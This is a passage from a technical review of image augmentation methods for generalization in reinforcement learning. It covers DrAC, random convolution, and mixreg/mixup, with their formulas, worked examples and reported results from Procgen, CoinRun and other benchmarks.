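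In this example, the update still correctly makes jumping more likely on the altered image and waiting less likely. The unclipped objective is a reasonable way to score a policy that acts on altered images, as long as the advantages still apply to them. But this policy starts far from the one that collected the data, so a few rare actions can dominate an update, and PPO's clip no longer properly limits how much the update changes the policy. A mild alteration that barely changes the action probabilities would do little harm, but a random convolution can change them a great deal.

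Using the altered image for both probabilities would bring the starting ratio back to 1, but Raileanu and colleagues also reject this, because the agent chose its actions after seeing the clean image. The batch therefore contains those actions in the wrong proportions for the altered image. In the example, waiting makes up 10% of the stored actions, but the policy would choose it half the time on the altered image. This objection doesn't apply to the method of Lee and colleagues either, because its agents choose their actions after seeing the filtered image.

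On three Procgen games, Raileanu and colleagues found that RAD with greyscale images or random convolutions did much worse than plain PPO, while their method with the same alterations did about as well as PPO or better. They attribute the gap to the probability ratio in PPO's objective. The comparison supports this explanation, but RAD also differs from their method in that it never trains the policy on clean images when it alters every minibatch.

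### DrAC: learning from clean images, with a penalty for disagreement

Data-regularized actor-critic (DrAC), the remedy that Raileanu and colleagues propose, leaves the PPO objective alone. Both probabilities in the ratio come from the clean image, and the altered image appears only in two added penalties:

$$G_\pi = \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid f(s,\nu))\big], \qquad G_V = \big(V(s) - V(f(s,\nu))\big)^2$$

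$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\,(G_\pi + G_V), \qquad \alpha_r = 0.1$$

The symbol $\nu$ stands for the settings of the alteration, such as the weights of a random convolution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. With $p$ for the clean image and $q$ for the altered one, it equals $\sum_a p(a)\log\big(p(a)/q(a)\big)$. For the agent at the pit, this comes to

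$$0.5\ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.20} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.40}{0.30} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.50} \approx 0.41.$$

If the value function gives 0.6 for the clean image and 0.2 for the altered one, $G_V$ is 0.16. The objective then falls by 0.1 × (0.41 + 0.16), or about 0.06.

In Raileanu and colleagues' pseudocode, the agent first plays on clean images. For each observation in a minibatch, the program then draws a separate alteration, computes the policy and value for the clean image, and uses them as targets for the altered one. These targets are held fixed, so the penalties change the weights only through the outputs for the altered image, and an alteration that hides the pit does not directly make the clean outputs worse. DrAC can still change the clean outputs indirectly, since both images pass through the same network. The feature-matching loss of Lee and colleagues, as they write it, moves both sets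 of features towards each other, so a bad alteration can directly affect the clean features.

DrAC also compares final outputs rather than hidden features. Two images can produce different features without penalty if they lead to the same action probabilities and value. The trained agent acts on the clean image with a single pass through the network, so it doesn't need to average over filters.

Raileanu and colleagues found that removing either penalty lowered scores on unseen Procgen levels, and that removing the policy penalty lowered them more. They give the two penalties the same weight and argue that the Adam optimizer will balance them because it rescales gradients. This is doubtful when the policy and value function share most of their layers, as theirs do. Adam rescales the combined gradient for each weight, so one penalty can still dominate if it is much larger than the other. Their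 search over six values of $\alpha_r$ is better evidence that the chosen setting works.

A later analysis also supports explicit penalties. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Jiang and Weng, 2024) studies a different family of algorithms, which learn a value for each action and reuse old experience. It proves that, for these algorithms, training directly on altered images also pushes the policy towards giving the same answer for each version of an image, but only if the learned values already agree across versions. These values usually do not agree early in training.

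Hu and colleagues also explain why the order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters. In DrAC's order, with the clean probabilities $p$ fixed, the penalty is a constant plus $-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a)$, which is smallest when the altered image gives the same probabilities. The reverse order gives

$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p] = -\sum_a q(a)\log p(a) - H(q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy, or randomness, of the policy on the altered image. Minimizing this also rewards random behaviour, and Hu and colleagues found training less stable with it. Direct training on altered images produces this reverse form.

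### The assumption behind the penalties

DrAC requires the alteration to be what Raileanu and colleagues call optimality-invariant, which means that for every observation and every setting $\nu$, the policy and the value should be the same before and after, so the best action must not change. Mirroring the image breaks this rule in a game where the character has to run right, because the coin appears on the left while the action that reaches it is still "right". A random convolution leaves every object in place, so it usually satisfies the rule unless the task depends on colour.

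Lee and colleagues also assume that the right action is the same under every filter, although they do not impose a penalty on the actions themselves. Their policy loss combines experience from thousands of filters, which helps only if this assumption holds. RAD needs it too, because it applies advantages measured on clean images to altered ones.

Even when the assumption holds, a network may take a long time to learn it. Hu and colleagues compared random convolutions with small random shifts of the image. They found that the network needed more updates to treat differently filtered images alike than to do the same for shifted images; there are infinitely many random filters but finitely many shifts. Using random convolutions to compute the targets for the value function made the learned values considerably more biased, but it did not make the targets much noisier, which had been a concern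 in earlier work. Making more updates for each step of play helped.

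## How much does random convolution help when only appearance changes?

A random convolution recolours a scene and leaves its objects in place, so it should do best on tests that change only colours and textures. In 2019, Lee and colleagues ran several tests of roughly this kind on CoinRun, a DeepMind Lab maze and a simulated robot arm. Random convolution beat every other perturbation and regularization method they tried, usually by a wide margin. They trained each kind of agent only three times, which is enough to establish large differences but not small ones.

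### One level with new backgrounds

The cleanest test uses a single CoinRun level with two moving obstacles. The agents train for 100 million time steps against a blue desert background, then play the same level against 26 other backgrounds, many of them pictures of outer space. Nothing else changes, so an agent that ignored the background would do equally well on all of them.

These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded, with the standard deviation over three runs for the unseen backgrounds:

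| Training method | Seen background | Unseen backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 100 | 34.6 ± 4.5 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of the network) | 100 | 25.3 ± 12.0 |
| Greyscale | 100 | 26.9 ± 13.1 |
| Batch normalization | 93.3 | 31.5 ± 13.1 |
| Penalty on large weights | 98.3 | 34.1 ± 5.4 |
| Colour inversion, half the time | 95.0 | 37.5 ± 0.8 |
| Cutout (random coloured rectangles) | 100 | 41.9 ± 5.5 |
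| Colour jitter | 100 | 43.1 ± 1.4 |
| Random convolution | 95.0 | 76.7 ± 1.3 |
| Random convolution and feature matching | 100 | 78.1 ± 3.5 |

Random convolution more than doubles PPO's success rate, while the next best method, colour jitter, adds less than nine percentage points. However, the jitter was mild, changing brightness, contrast and saturation by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 and leaving the hue alone. It could make a blue sky paler or darker, while a random convolution can turn the sky almost any colour. Strong recolouring therefore beat mild recolouring in this test, but a stronger jitter might have closed part of the gap.

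Feature matching raised success on the unseen backgrounds by only 1.4 points, less than the standard error of the difference (about 2.2 points, with three runs of each method). Success on the training background rose from 95% to 100%, but the runs without feature matching varied by about seven points on that background.

Since the level never changes, the agent only has to recognize familiar situations against a new background, so it could pass this test and still be unable to play a new level.

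### Half the artwork held out

For a larger test, Lee and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels with half of the game's artwork and tested them on 1,000 other levels with the other half. Each half has 17 backgrounds. The ground is dirt, grass or planet in training and sand, snow or stone in the test, and the characters and moving obstacles also look different. The backgrounds differ in style too, since 12 of the 17 in the test come from collections of space scenes, while many of those in training are ordinary landscapes.

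The success rate was 39.8% with cutout and 58.7% with random convolution and feature matching. This is a large gain, but random convolution with feature matching still scored about 41 points below the 99.6% it reached on its training levels.

Some of that gap comes from layout, because the test levels also have new pits and platforms. For comparison, the deeper network of Cobbe and colleagues solved 80.3% of new levels with familiar artwork after training on 500 levels. The two experiments differ in other ways, including the length of training, but 58.7% is so far below 80.3% that unfamiliar artwork probably still caused many failures with random convolution.

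### A maze and a robot arm

In the DeepMind Lab test, the agent explores a small maze from a first-person view for 90 seconds. Each time it finds a goal object, it earns ten points and restarts from a random place. Lee and colleagues trained each agent in one maze with one style of wall and floor, then tested it in the same maze with 36 unseen combinations of styles. They repeated this for ten maze layouts.

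PPO scored 352.5 in the training style and only 55.4 ± 33.2 in the new ones, or about five goals instead of 35. With random convolution and feature matching, the scores were 368.0 and 358.2 ± 81.5, so the agent lost almost nothing. This is a much better result than on CoinRun with held-out artwork, perhaps because the layout stays the same and, as Lee and colleagues point out, simply moving around and recognizing the goal is enough for a high score. (Their introduction attributes the 55.4 to cutout, but their results table gives it as the score of plain PPO.)

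In the robot test, which runs in a simulator called Surreal, an arm has to lift a block from a random place on a table. The agents trained in one scene and were tested in five others with different styles of table, floor and block. PPO scored 59.2 ± 31.9, cutout 31.3, and random convolution with feature matching 356.8 ± 15.4. The policy also receives the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, which do not depend on how the scene looks, so PPO's low score shows that correct information about the arm does not make up for a misread image.

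In both tasks, random convolution in a single scene even beat domain randomization over many scenes.

An adversarial attack also changes only the image. Lee and colleagues shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that made the agent's preferred action less likely. On the single CoinRun level, this cut success from 100% to 61.5% for PPO, but only to 88.0% for their method. The advantage was much smaller with 500 levels, where PPO lost 19.5% of its score and their method 15.3%, and in the maze, where the losses were 53.6% and 50.0%. They attacked the agents in the training scenes, so these results measure resistance to a small, deliberate disturbance, not to new artwork.

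### Bright dogs and dark cats

Photographs allow a more direct test of whether random convolution stops a network from relying on colour. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018), a paper about biased training data, sorted a public collection of dog and cat pictures by coat colour and left out ambiguous animals such as dalmatians. Following the same approach, Lee and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. With this split, a classifier that used only brightness could label every training image correctly and still get every test image wrong.

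The plain network got 40.3% of the test images right, which is worse than guessing. Cutout and colour jitter barely helped, at 41.2% and 43.5%. Greyscale raised accuracy to 70.9%, and random convolution raised it to 84.4%.

The greyscale result is surprising because converting a picture of a bright dog to grey leaves the dog bright. The plain network must have relied heavily on hue as well as brightness. The benefit of greyscale depends on the data. When Xu and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits in new styles, it raised average accuracy by only 1.5 points.

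Accuracy averaged only 47.1% and varied by 15 points between runs when half the images had their colours inverted, even though this should make brightness useless. A network can probably recognize an inverted image and reverse its rule for it, but learning a separate rule for each of an unlimited number of random filters would be much harder.

*Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) points out, for the same kind of data, that coat and species are indistinguishable as signals when they always coincide. The training images therefore do not show that species is the right thing to learn. Random convolution succeeds here because it makes colour unreliable, which builds in the assumption that colour does not matter. If the task had been to sort animals by coat, the same filter would have damaged the information needed for the task.

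The 84.4% may also somewhat overstate performance without knowledge of the test, because Lee and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size using 1,000 validation images of dark dogs and bright cats, the same combination as in the test. They did this for every method, so the ranking is still informative. The method from *Learning Not to Learn* reached 90.3%, but it used labels for coat brightness and a network pretrained on ImageNet.

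Other perturbations can also make a network rely more on shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), a network trained with strong colour distortion, blur, noise and gentler cropping favoured shape over texture in 55.2% of cases, and in 62.2% after longer training. This is another reason not to draw broad conclusions from the poor results of mild colour jitter.

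### Do the agents represent matching scenes alike?

If an agent has learned to ignore the background, its network should compute similar features for the same moment of play against two different backgrounds. Lee and colleagues tested this with a measure called cycle-consistency. They recorded people playing the single CoinRun level with different backgrounds and fed the frames to the trained networks.

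Let $v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the frames of one recording and $u_1, u_2, \dots$ the frames of another, and let $h$ be the features in the network's second-to-last layer. Start from frame $v_i$, find the frame $u_j$ with the most similar features, then go back to the most similar frame $v_k$:

$$j=\arg\min_m \lVert h(v_i)-h(u_m)\rVert^2,\qquad k=\arg\min_m \lVert h(v_m)-h(u_j)\rVert^2$$

The frame counts as consistent if $k$ differs from $i$ by at most one. For example, frame 40 passes if it leads to frame 43 in the other recording and back to frame 41, but fails if it leads back to frame 12. A stricter three-way version goes through two other recordings and requires the frame to return along both possible routes.

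With plain PPO, 18.9% of frames passed the two-way test and 4.4% passed the three-way test. Random convolution raised these figures to 64.7% and 39.3%, and adding feature matching raised them to 67.8% and 43.3%. The figures for random convolution alone are better evidence, because feature matching directly trains the same layer to produce this kind of similarity.

High consistency does not guarantee that the agent can do the task. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SECANT*, repeated the measurement on two simulated robot tasks, with 15 frames from each recording. Random matching would score about 19%, since most frames have three acceptable return points out of 15. The plain agent scored 24% when fitting a nut onto a peg and 20% when lifting a pot with two arms. Network randomization scored 48% and 40%, but on the three-way test it did no better than the plain agent. It also failed to lift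 the pot in scenes with new textures, although its two-way score on that task was twice the plain agent's.

Lee and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They measured how widely each map spread using its entropy, $-\sum p\log p$, where $p$ is each cell's share of the map's total. PPO's entropy rose from 2.77 on the training background to 3.54 on new ones, while their method's rose only from 2.28 to 2.44. If the logarithms are natural, PPO's map went from the equivalent of about 16 equally active cells to about 34, and their method's from about 10 to about 11.

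A compact map shows that a few regions of the image dominate the decision, but they could be the wrong regions. An agent that reacted only to one bright cloud would also produce a map with low entropy. In the example images, the maps of Lee and colleagues' agent are centred on obstacles and coins, but these images come from a single level.

### Placing the filter, and leaving it out

The finding that a random layer works best at the input comes from the 500-level CoinRun test, without feature matching. That test changes artwork and layout, so randomizing a deeper layer might still help with other changes.

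In the same test, the best share of unaltered images was 10%. For handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues chose half. The best share should be higher when the test scenes look more like the training scenes, so neither number is likely to be right everywhere. Xu and colleagues chose their share by comparing scores on the four test collections. If Lee and colleagues also chose theirs after seeing scores on the held-out artwork, the reported 58.7% is slightly optimistic.

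### Later tests

Fan and colleagues provide the most useful independent check, because they ran network randomization as a competitor to their own method. They combined it with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, and used ten runs for DMControl and five for the other tasks. The table gives average rewards for the first three tests and metres driven without a collision for the last three, which use the driving simulator CARLA:

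| Test | Plain SAC | SAC with random crops | SAC with network randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl, new colours (mean of eight tasks) | 333 | 473 | 726 |
| Door opening, new textures (easy set) | 17 | 10 | 438 |
| Two-arm lifting, new textures (easy set) | 29 | 23 | 62 |
| Driving, clear noon (training) | 282 | 684 | 648 |
| Driving, wet and cloudy noon | 180 | 283 | 557 |
| Driving, wet sunset | 57 | 26 | 284 |

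On DMControl, network randomization beat the five other existing methods in the comparison on all eight tasks. This result strongly supports the 2019 findings, with a different algorithm, different tasks and more runs. Network randomization also succeeded at the door-opening task in scenes where plain SAC failed completely. On two-arm lifting, however, its reward was below 100, which Fan and colleagues count as failure. We cannot tell from the test scores alone whether the new textures caused this failure or the agent had never learned to lift the pot.

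In the driving tests, network randomization lost only 14% of its distance at a wet, cloudy noon but 56% at a wet sunset. The difference may arise because low sun adds shadows and reflections to only some parts of the road, whereas a random convolution applies the same filter to the whole image.

Random convolution can help more when it does not interfere with reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues first train an expert on randomly cropped images, then train a second network to copy the expert's actions from strongly altered images. With random convolution as the only strong alteration, the second network scored 866 on a walking task with new colours, compared with 671 for network randomization, and 860 compared with 681 on swinging up a pole. On a running task, the scores were almost equal, at 318 and 309. On the first two tasks, part of the difficulty seems to come from using randomized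 images during reinforcement learning.

More recent evidence suggests that the training background matters a great deal. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a platform game that can change one aspect of appearance at a time. They trained PPO ten times for each of 34 pairs of training and test scenes. Agents trained on a black background succeeded in 90% of attempts there and in 7% on a purple one. When agents trained on one background picture and were tested on another, success fell only from 94% to 85%, and with three training pictures it did not fall.

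That small loss contrasts with PPO's collapse on the single CoinRun level, where the training background was also a picture. The comparison is imperfect because the games differ, and Cherepanov and colleagues keep the best score from any point in training, which favours the agent. Constantly jumping to the right also succeeds 59% of the time in their game. Even so, the 42-point gain on CoinRun probably overstates how much random convolution would help an agent that already trains with several varied backgrounds.

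Cherepanov and colleagues tested cutout but not random convolution. Cutout improved PPO's results on seven of the eight hardest pairs, but large gaps remained. Rotating all hues by 180 degrees cut plain PPO's success rate from 86% to 1%, so a method that recolours images could still help a lot.

Researchers now tend to use random convolution as part of a larger method. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* reports that random convolution works better than random overlay when the test changes colours. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) picks one of the two at random for each training batch.

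*VIGOR* (2026) instead tests whether the choice of alteration matters. It trains an agent to form consistent internal representations of altered images, and on a walking task it replaces random overlay with either random convolution or a filter that masks some of the image's frequencies. All three versions generalized well, which the paper takes as proof that the consistency, not the alteration, is responsible. The result shows that the choice among these three alterations matters little on this task, but it cannot separate the effect of consistency from that of strong alteration in general, because every version has both.

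## How does mixreg combine observations from different levels, and why mix the targets too?

Mixreg averages two observations pixel by pixel, usually from different levels. Neither observation's training target quite fits the result, so Wang and colleagues average the targets too. They took this idea from mixup, a method for training image classifiers. Random convolution, by contrast, can leave the target unchanged.

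### Mixup: training on the lines between examples

Mixup comes from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*. It takes two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and trains the network on a blend of both:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The mixing coefficient $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If a blend is 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph, the network should assign probability 0.7 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog".

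Ordinary training checks a network's output only at the training examples. A large network can memorize these, and its output anywhere else could then be almost anything. Vicinal risk minimization addresses this by also training on points in a neighbourhood of each example. For photographs, these points can be mirrored or slightly rotated copies, but someone has to know which changes preserve the label. Mixup avoids this requirement by extending each example's neighbourhood towards every other example, so that the training data cover the line segments between all pairs, as *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes it. A set of 1,000 images has 499,500 such segments.

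The coefficient comes from a Beta($\alpha,\alpha$) distribution, which treats the two images symmetrically. At $\alpha=1$ every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, nearly every blend is a copy of one of the two images, and mixup becomes ordinary training.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, mixup cut the error of a standard network from 5.6% to 4.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the error fell from 25.6% to 21.1%. Blending only images of the same class reduced the error much less. On ImageNet, values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4 helped, and large values caused underfitting. Zhang and colleagues also suggested applying mixup to reinforcement learning, though they called the idea speculative.

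### What mixup penalizes

A network can match every blended target exactly only if its output changes in a straight line from one example to the next. Any bend on the way costs something. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, made this precise with a second-order approximation. They showed that the mixup loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus three extra terms, one of which is

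$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-\lambda)^2]}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h''\big(f(x_i)\big)\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\Big[\big(\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(r-x_i)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $r$ is a random training example, and $h''$ depends on the loss and equals 1 for squared error. In this formula, $\lambda$ follows a Beta distribution tilted towards $x_i$. The squared bracket measures how steeply the output changes in the direction of another training example. The formula adds no penalty for steepness in directions in which the training images never differ.

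Taken alone, this term would favour a flat network, which would be useless when two images really do have different targets. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, grouped the terms differently. For squared error, their main penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert \nabla f(\tilde{x}_i) - J^{(i)}\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is now the average blend in which $x_i$ has the larger weight, $J^{(i)}$ is the slope of a linear regression of the targets on the images, and the norm gives more weight to directions in which the images vary more. So mixup pulls the network's slope towards that of a good linear fit. If the model is already linear and the loss is squared error, mixup doesn't change the solution at all. If only the inputs are blended, $J^{(i)}$ becomes zero, because the target no longer moves with the image, and the penalty flattens the network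 around each example.

PPO trains its value function with a squared error, so this analysis applies fairly directly to the value function. It applies less well to the policy, because mixreg switches abruptly from one parent's action to the other's.

Mixing targets linearly can also produce wrong targets. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the correct output is the square of the input. Halfway between inputs 0 and 2, mixup's target is 2, but the correct output is 1, so mixup moves a model away from a perfect fit. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs data on which mixup fails to minimize the ordinary training loss, but proves that mixup does minimize this loss under mild conditions. In a game, wrong targets are probably harmful only for blends that look like real frames, since the agent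 never has to act on any others.

*Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) reports that the benefit of mixup can also reverse when training runs too long. According to *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024), one explanation is that the network first learns the real patterns and then fits the noise in the blended labels. An agent may be less prone to this than a classifier that sees the same photographs hundreds of times, because it keeps collecting new frames.

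### Mixreg's formulas for PPO

PPO has no labels, but each stored time step has several numbers that its loss needs. As in RAD, the training program alters frames only for the update. For time steps $i$ and $j$, Wang and colleagues compute:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{observation:}\quad & \tilde{s} = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)s_j\\
\text{advantage:}\quad & \tilde{A} = \lambda A_i + (1-\lambda)A_j\\
\text{value target:}\quad & \tilde{V}^{\text{targ}} = \lambda V^{\text{targ}}_i + (1-\lambda)V^{\text{targ}}_j\\
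\text{old value:}\quad & \tilde{V}_{\text{old}} = \lambda V_{\text{old}}(s_i) + (1-\lambda)V_{\text{old}}(s_j)\\
\text{old action probability:}\quad & \tilde{\pi}_{\text{old}} = \lambda \pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{old}}(a_j\mid s_j)
\end{aligned}$$

Procgen's actions are discrete, so actions such as "jump" and "walk" can't be averaged. Mixreg instead gives the mixed observation the action $\tilde{a}$ of whichever original observation has the larger weight: $a_i$ if $\lambda\ge 0.5$, and $a_j$ otherwise.

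These numbers go into the usual PPO losses. The probability ratio becomes $\tilde{\rho}=\pi_{\text{new}}(\tilde{a}\mid\tilde{s})/\tilde{\pi}_{\text{old}}$, which multiplies $\tilde{A}$ inside the clipped objective. The value function learns to output $\tilde{V}^{\text{targ}}$ for the blended frame. The value loss also uses the old value, because this version of PPO clips changes in the value estimate. PPO's small bonus for randomness uses the current policy's action probabilities on the blended frame.

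Every stored time step gets its own $\lambda$ and a random partner from the same batch. The partner can come from the same level, but it nearly always comes from a different one. Wang and colleagues run 256 copies of the game for 256 steps, which gives 65,536 time steps per batch. If each copy stayed on one level, chosen at random from 500, two random time steps would share a level about 0.6% of the time. With only ten training levels, this would rise to about 10%.

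### Two frames blended at 70 to 30

Suppose one frame shows the character at the edge of a pit under a bright sky, and the other shows an open corridor in a dark cave. The agent jumped in the first and walked in the second. Let $\lambda=0.7$, a value chosen for illustration.

| | Pit (weight 0.7) | Corridor (weight 0.3) | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of one pixel | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Action | Jump | Walk | Jump |
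| Old action probability | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Advantage | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.11 |
| Old value | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Value target | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

The blended frame looks like the pit with a faint corridor over it. The value function should output 0.62 for it, and the policy should make jumping more likely, though by about half as much as for the pit frame alone.

The mixed sample takes its action from one parent but blends both parents' advantages, so the update can discourage a good action. If walking in the corridor had an advantage of −0.60, the blended advantage would be −0.04, and the update would discourage the jump. This probably does little harm on average. Advantages average roughly zero over a batch, so random partners raise a jump's credit about as often as they lower it.

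The probability ratio is more awkward. Before any update, the network might give jumping a probability of 0.45 on the blended frame. The ratio would then be 0.45/0.59 = 0.76, but PPO assumes that it starts at 1. The mismatch arises partly because the network isn't linear and partly because the 0.59 includes the probability of walking, while the numerator is the probability of jumping. Raileanu and colleagues criticized RAD for a similar mismatch.

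The problem is worst for rare actions. Suppose the frame for an action with probability 0.02 is blended, at a weight of 0.9, with the frame for an action that had probability 0.98. The blended old probability is 0.116. Even if the network still gives the rare action a probability of 0.02 on the blended frame, the ratio of new to old probability is only 0.17. If the blended advantage is negative, PPO's clipping then stops the update from discouraging the action.

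### Most blends are close to one parent

A blend at 70 to 30 is stronger than usual. Wang and colleagues use $\alpha=0.2$, from the range that had worked for ImageNet. The density of $\lambda$ is then

$$p(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda^{-0.8}(1-\lambda)^{-0.8}}{B}, \qquad B\approx 9.50,$$

which rises steeply towards both 0 and 1. For small $x$ the factor $(1-\lambda)^{-0.8}$ is close to 1, so the probability that $\lambda$ is below $x$ is about $5x^{0.2}/9.50$. At $x=0.1$ this gives 33%, or 34% without the approximation. The other end contributes the same amount, so in 67% of blends one parent has at least 90% of the weight.

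| Weight of the heavier parent | Share of blends, $\alpha=0.2$ | Share of blends, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 42% | 2% |
| 90% to 99% | 25% | 18% |
| 70% to 90% | 19% | 40% |
| 50% to 70% | 13% | 40% |

With mixreg's setting, more than two fifths of the training frames are almost exact copies of real ones, and the observation with the smaller weight in each mix contributes only 10% on average. This keeps most training frames close to what the agent sees in play and also limits the error in the probability ratios.

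Wang and colleagues found lower scores in some games with stronger blending ($\alpha=1$). When a reviewer remarked that the settings looked fairly similar, they pointed to noticeable drops in Starpilot, Climber and Fruitbot.

On average over the frames it could be mixed with, mixing also moves each frame and its target about 10% of the way towards the average frame and the average target. For classifiers, Carratino and colleagues proposed moving each test image towards the average image in the same way, then reversing the effect on the output. This correction improved accuracy on ordinary test photographs but worsened almost every measure on several sets of corrupted ones. Unseen levels may be more like the corrupted photographs, so it isn't clear that the correction would improve mixreg.

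### The version for Q-learning

Q-learning has no separate policy. Its network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future return from taking action $a$ after observation $s$, and the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. The target for each estimate is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Mixreg blends the rewards and the next values, with $s'$ for the next observation and $\bar{Q}$ for an older copy of the network:

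$$\tilde{R}=\lambda R_i+(1-\lambda)R_j,\qquad \tilde{Q}(a')=\lambda \bar{Q}(s'_i,a')+(1-\lambda)\bar{Q}(s'_j,a')$$

$$\text{minimize the average of } \Big(\tilde{R}+\gamma\max_{a'}\tilde{Q}(a')-Q(\tilde{s},\tilde{a})\Big)^2$$

The maximum is taken after blending, so the target can differ from the weighted average of the parents' own targets. Suppose jumping is worth 0.9 and walking 0.2 in the first next frame, while jumping is worth 0.1 and walking 0.8 in the second. At $\lambda=0.7$ the blended values are 0.66 for jumping and 0.38 for walking, so the maximum is 0.66. The weighted average of the two best values would be 0.87. The blended target can never exceed that average, and it is lower whenever the best action differs between the two frames. This may partly offset Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values.

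In their experiments, Wang and colleagues use Rainbow, a DQN variant that predicts a distribution of returns, so they blend the predicted probabilities instead of single values. They take the next action and the discount from whichever of the two observations has the larger mixing weight. The two discounts can differ because the discount drops to zero when an episode ends.

### What happens when only the observations are mixed

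To test whether blending the targets matters, Wang and colleagues trained agents on blended frames but paired each frame with the unblended target of whichever original frame had more weight in the blend. In some games these agents did no better than plain PPO. Full mixreg, which blends both frames and targets, did better. They concluded that the extra variety from blending frames is useful only if the targets are blended too.

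A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues called this comparison ill-formed because blending two frames almost never leaves the correct value unchanged. The agents therefore learn from wrong targets, and that error could cancel any benefit from more varied images. Wang and colleagues agreed that the target usually doesn't match, but said they had included the comparison for completeness because ordinary data augmentation also alters the image and keeps the target.

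The reviewer is right that the ablation cannot show whether varied images help by themselves. Random overlay blends a frame with an unrelated photograph, and keeping the frame's target makes sense there because the photograph has no value in the game. In mixreg, the second image is a game frame with its own value, so keeping one parent's target introduces an error, though often a small one. In the worked example the target would be 0.80 instead of 0.62, but in two thirds of blends it would be off by at most a tenth of the difference between the parents' targets. It is also debatable whether the blended target is more "correct", since the game never produces such a frame. Blending does make the target change gradually from one frame's value to the other's. Without it, the target in the example stays at 0.80 until the weights are equal and then drops to 0.20.

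Image classifiers show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation on CIFAR-10 using the same rule for unblended labels. The error was 5.53% with ordinary training, 5.17% when they blended only the images, and 4.24% when they blended the labels too. Blending only the images gave just over a quarter of the gain, and with a stronger penalty on large weights it did worse than ordinary training, with an error of 5.72% against 5.18%.

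### Does smoothness explain the benefit?

Wang and colleagues suggest that mixreg works because it makes the training data more diverse, the learned functions smoother and the network's internal features better. The data is more diverse only in a limited sense, because the network sees frames that no level contains but no new sequences of play. For example, an agent that has never encountered a moving platform will not learn to time a jump onto one from a mixture of two frames showing still platforms. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (2026) makes the same criticism of an earlier method that interpolated between states.

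To examine smoothness, Wang and colleagues took three random frames from the test levels of each of six games and plotted the value function over all blends of the three. The surfaces were smoother with full mixreg than with blended observations alone. Mixreg trains the value function to change in a straight line between frames, which is close to training it to be smooth on blends. The result is still somewhat informative because the smoothness carries over to frames from new levels, but the agent never sees a blend when it plays, and the plots do not show how the value changes between real frames as the character moves.

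The other test of smoothness uses real frames. Wang and colleagues drew a million pairs of observations and, with $f$ now standing for the network's internal features, computed

$$\max_{i,j}\frac{\lVert f(s_i)-f(s_j)\rVert}{\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert}.$$

The empirical Lipschitz constant estimates the largest change in the features per unit of change in the image. It was smaller with mixreg than with plain PPO, which the mixreg paper took to imply a smoother policy.

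That inference is weak, because a network could halve all its features and double the weights of its last layer, which would halve the constant but leave every action probability the same. Computing the ratio for the action probabilities instead would avoid this problem. A smoother policy also isn't always better, because a projectile a few pixels wide may be the agent's only reason to dodge.

The fine-tuning experiments are more convincing, because they measure scores. After training, Wang and colleagues froze the layers that extract features from the image and trained only the final layers on the test levels, for 60 million time steps. Agents originally trained with mixreg scored much higher than those trained with plain PPO. In another experiment, they let all the layers change, and the mixreg agents learned the test levels in far fewer steps than an agent that started from scratch. All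 the fine-tuning used plain PPO, so the advantage must come from what the network had learned earlier. This is good evidence that mixreg produces better features, but it does not explain how.

Wang and colleagues conceded in their reply to the reviewers that the deeper reason why mixing improves generalization is still unclear. The area chair noted that several reviewers wanted stronger analysis because mixreg follows mixup so closely.

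### Two rival explanations

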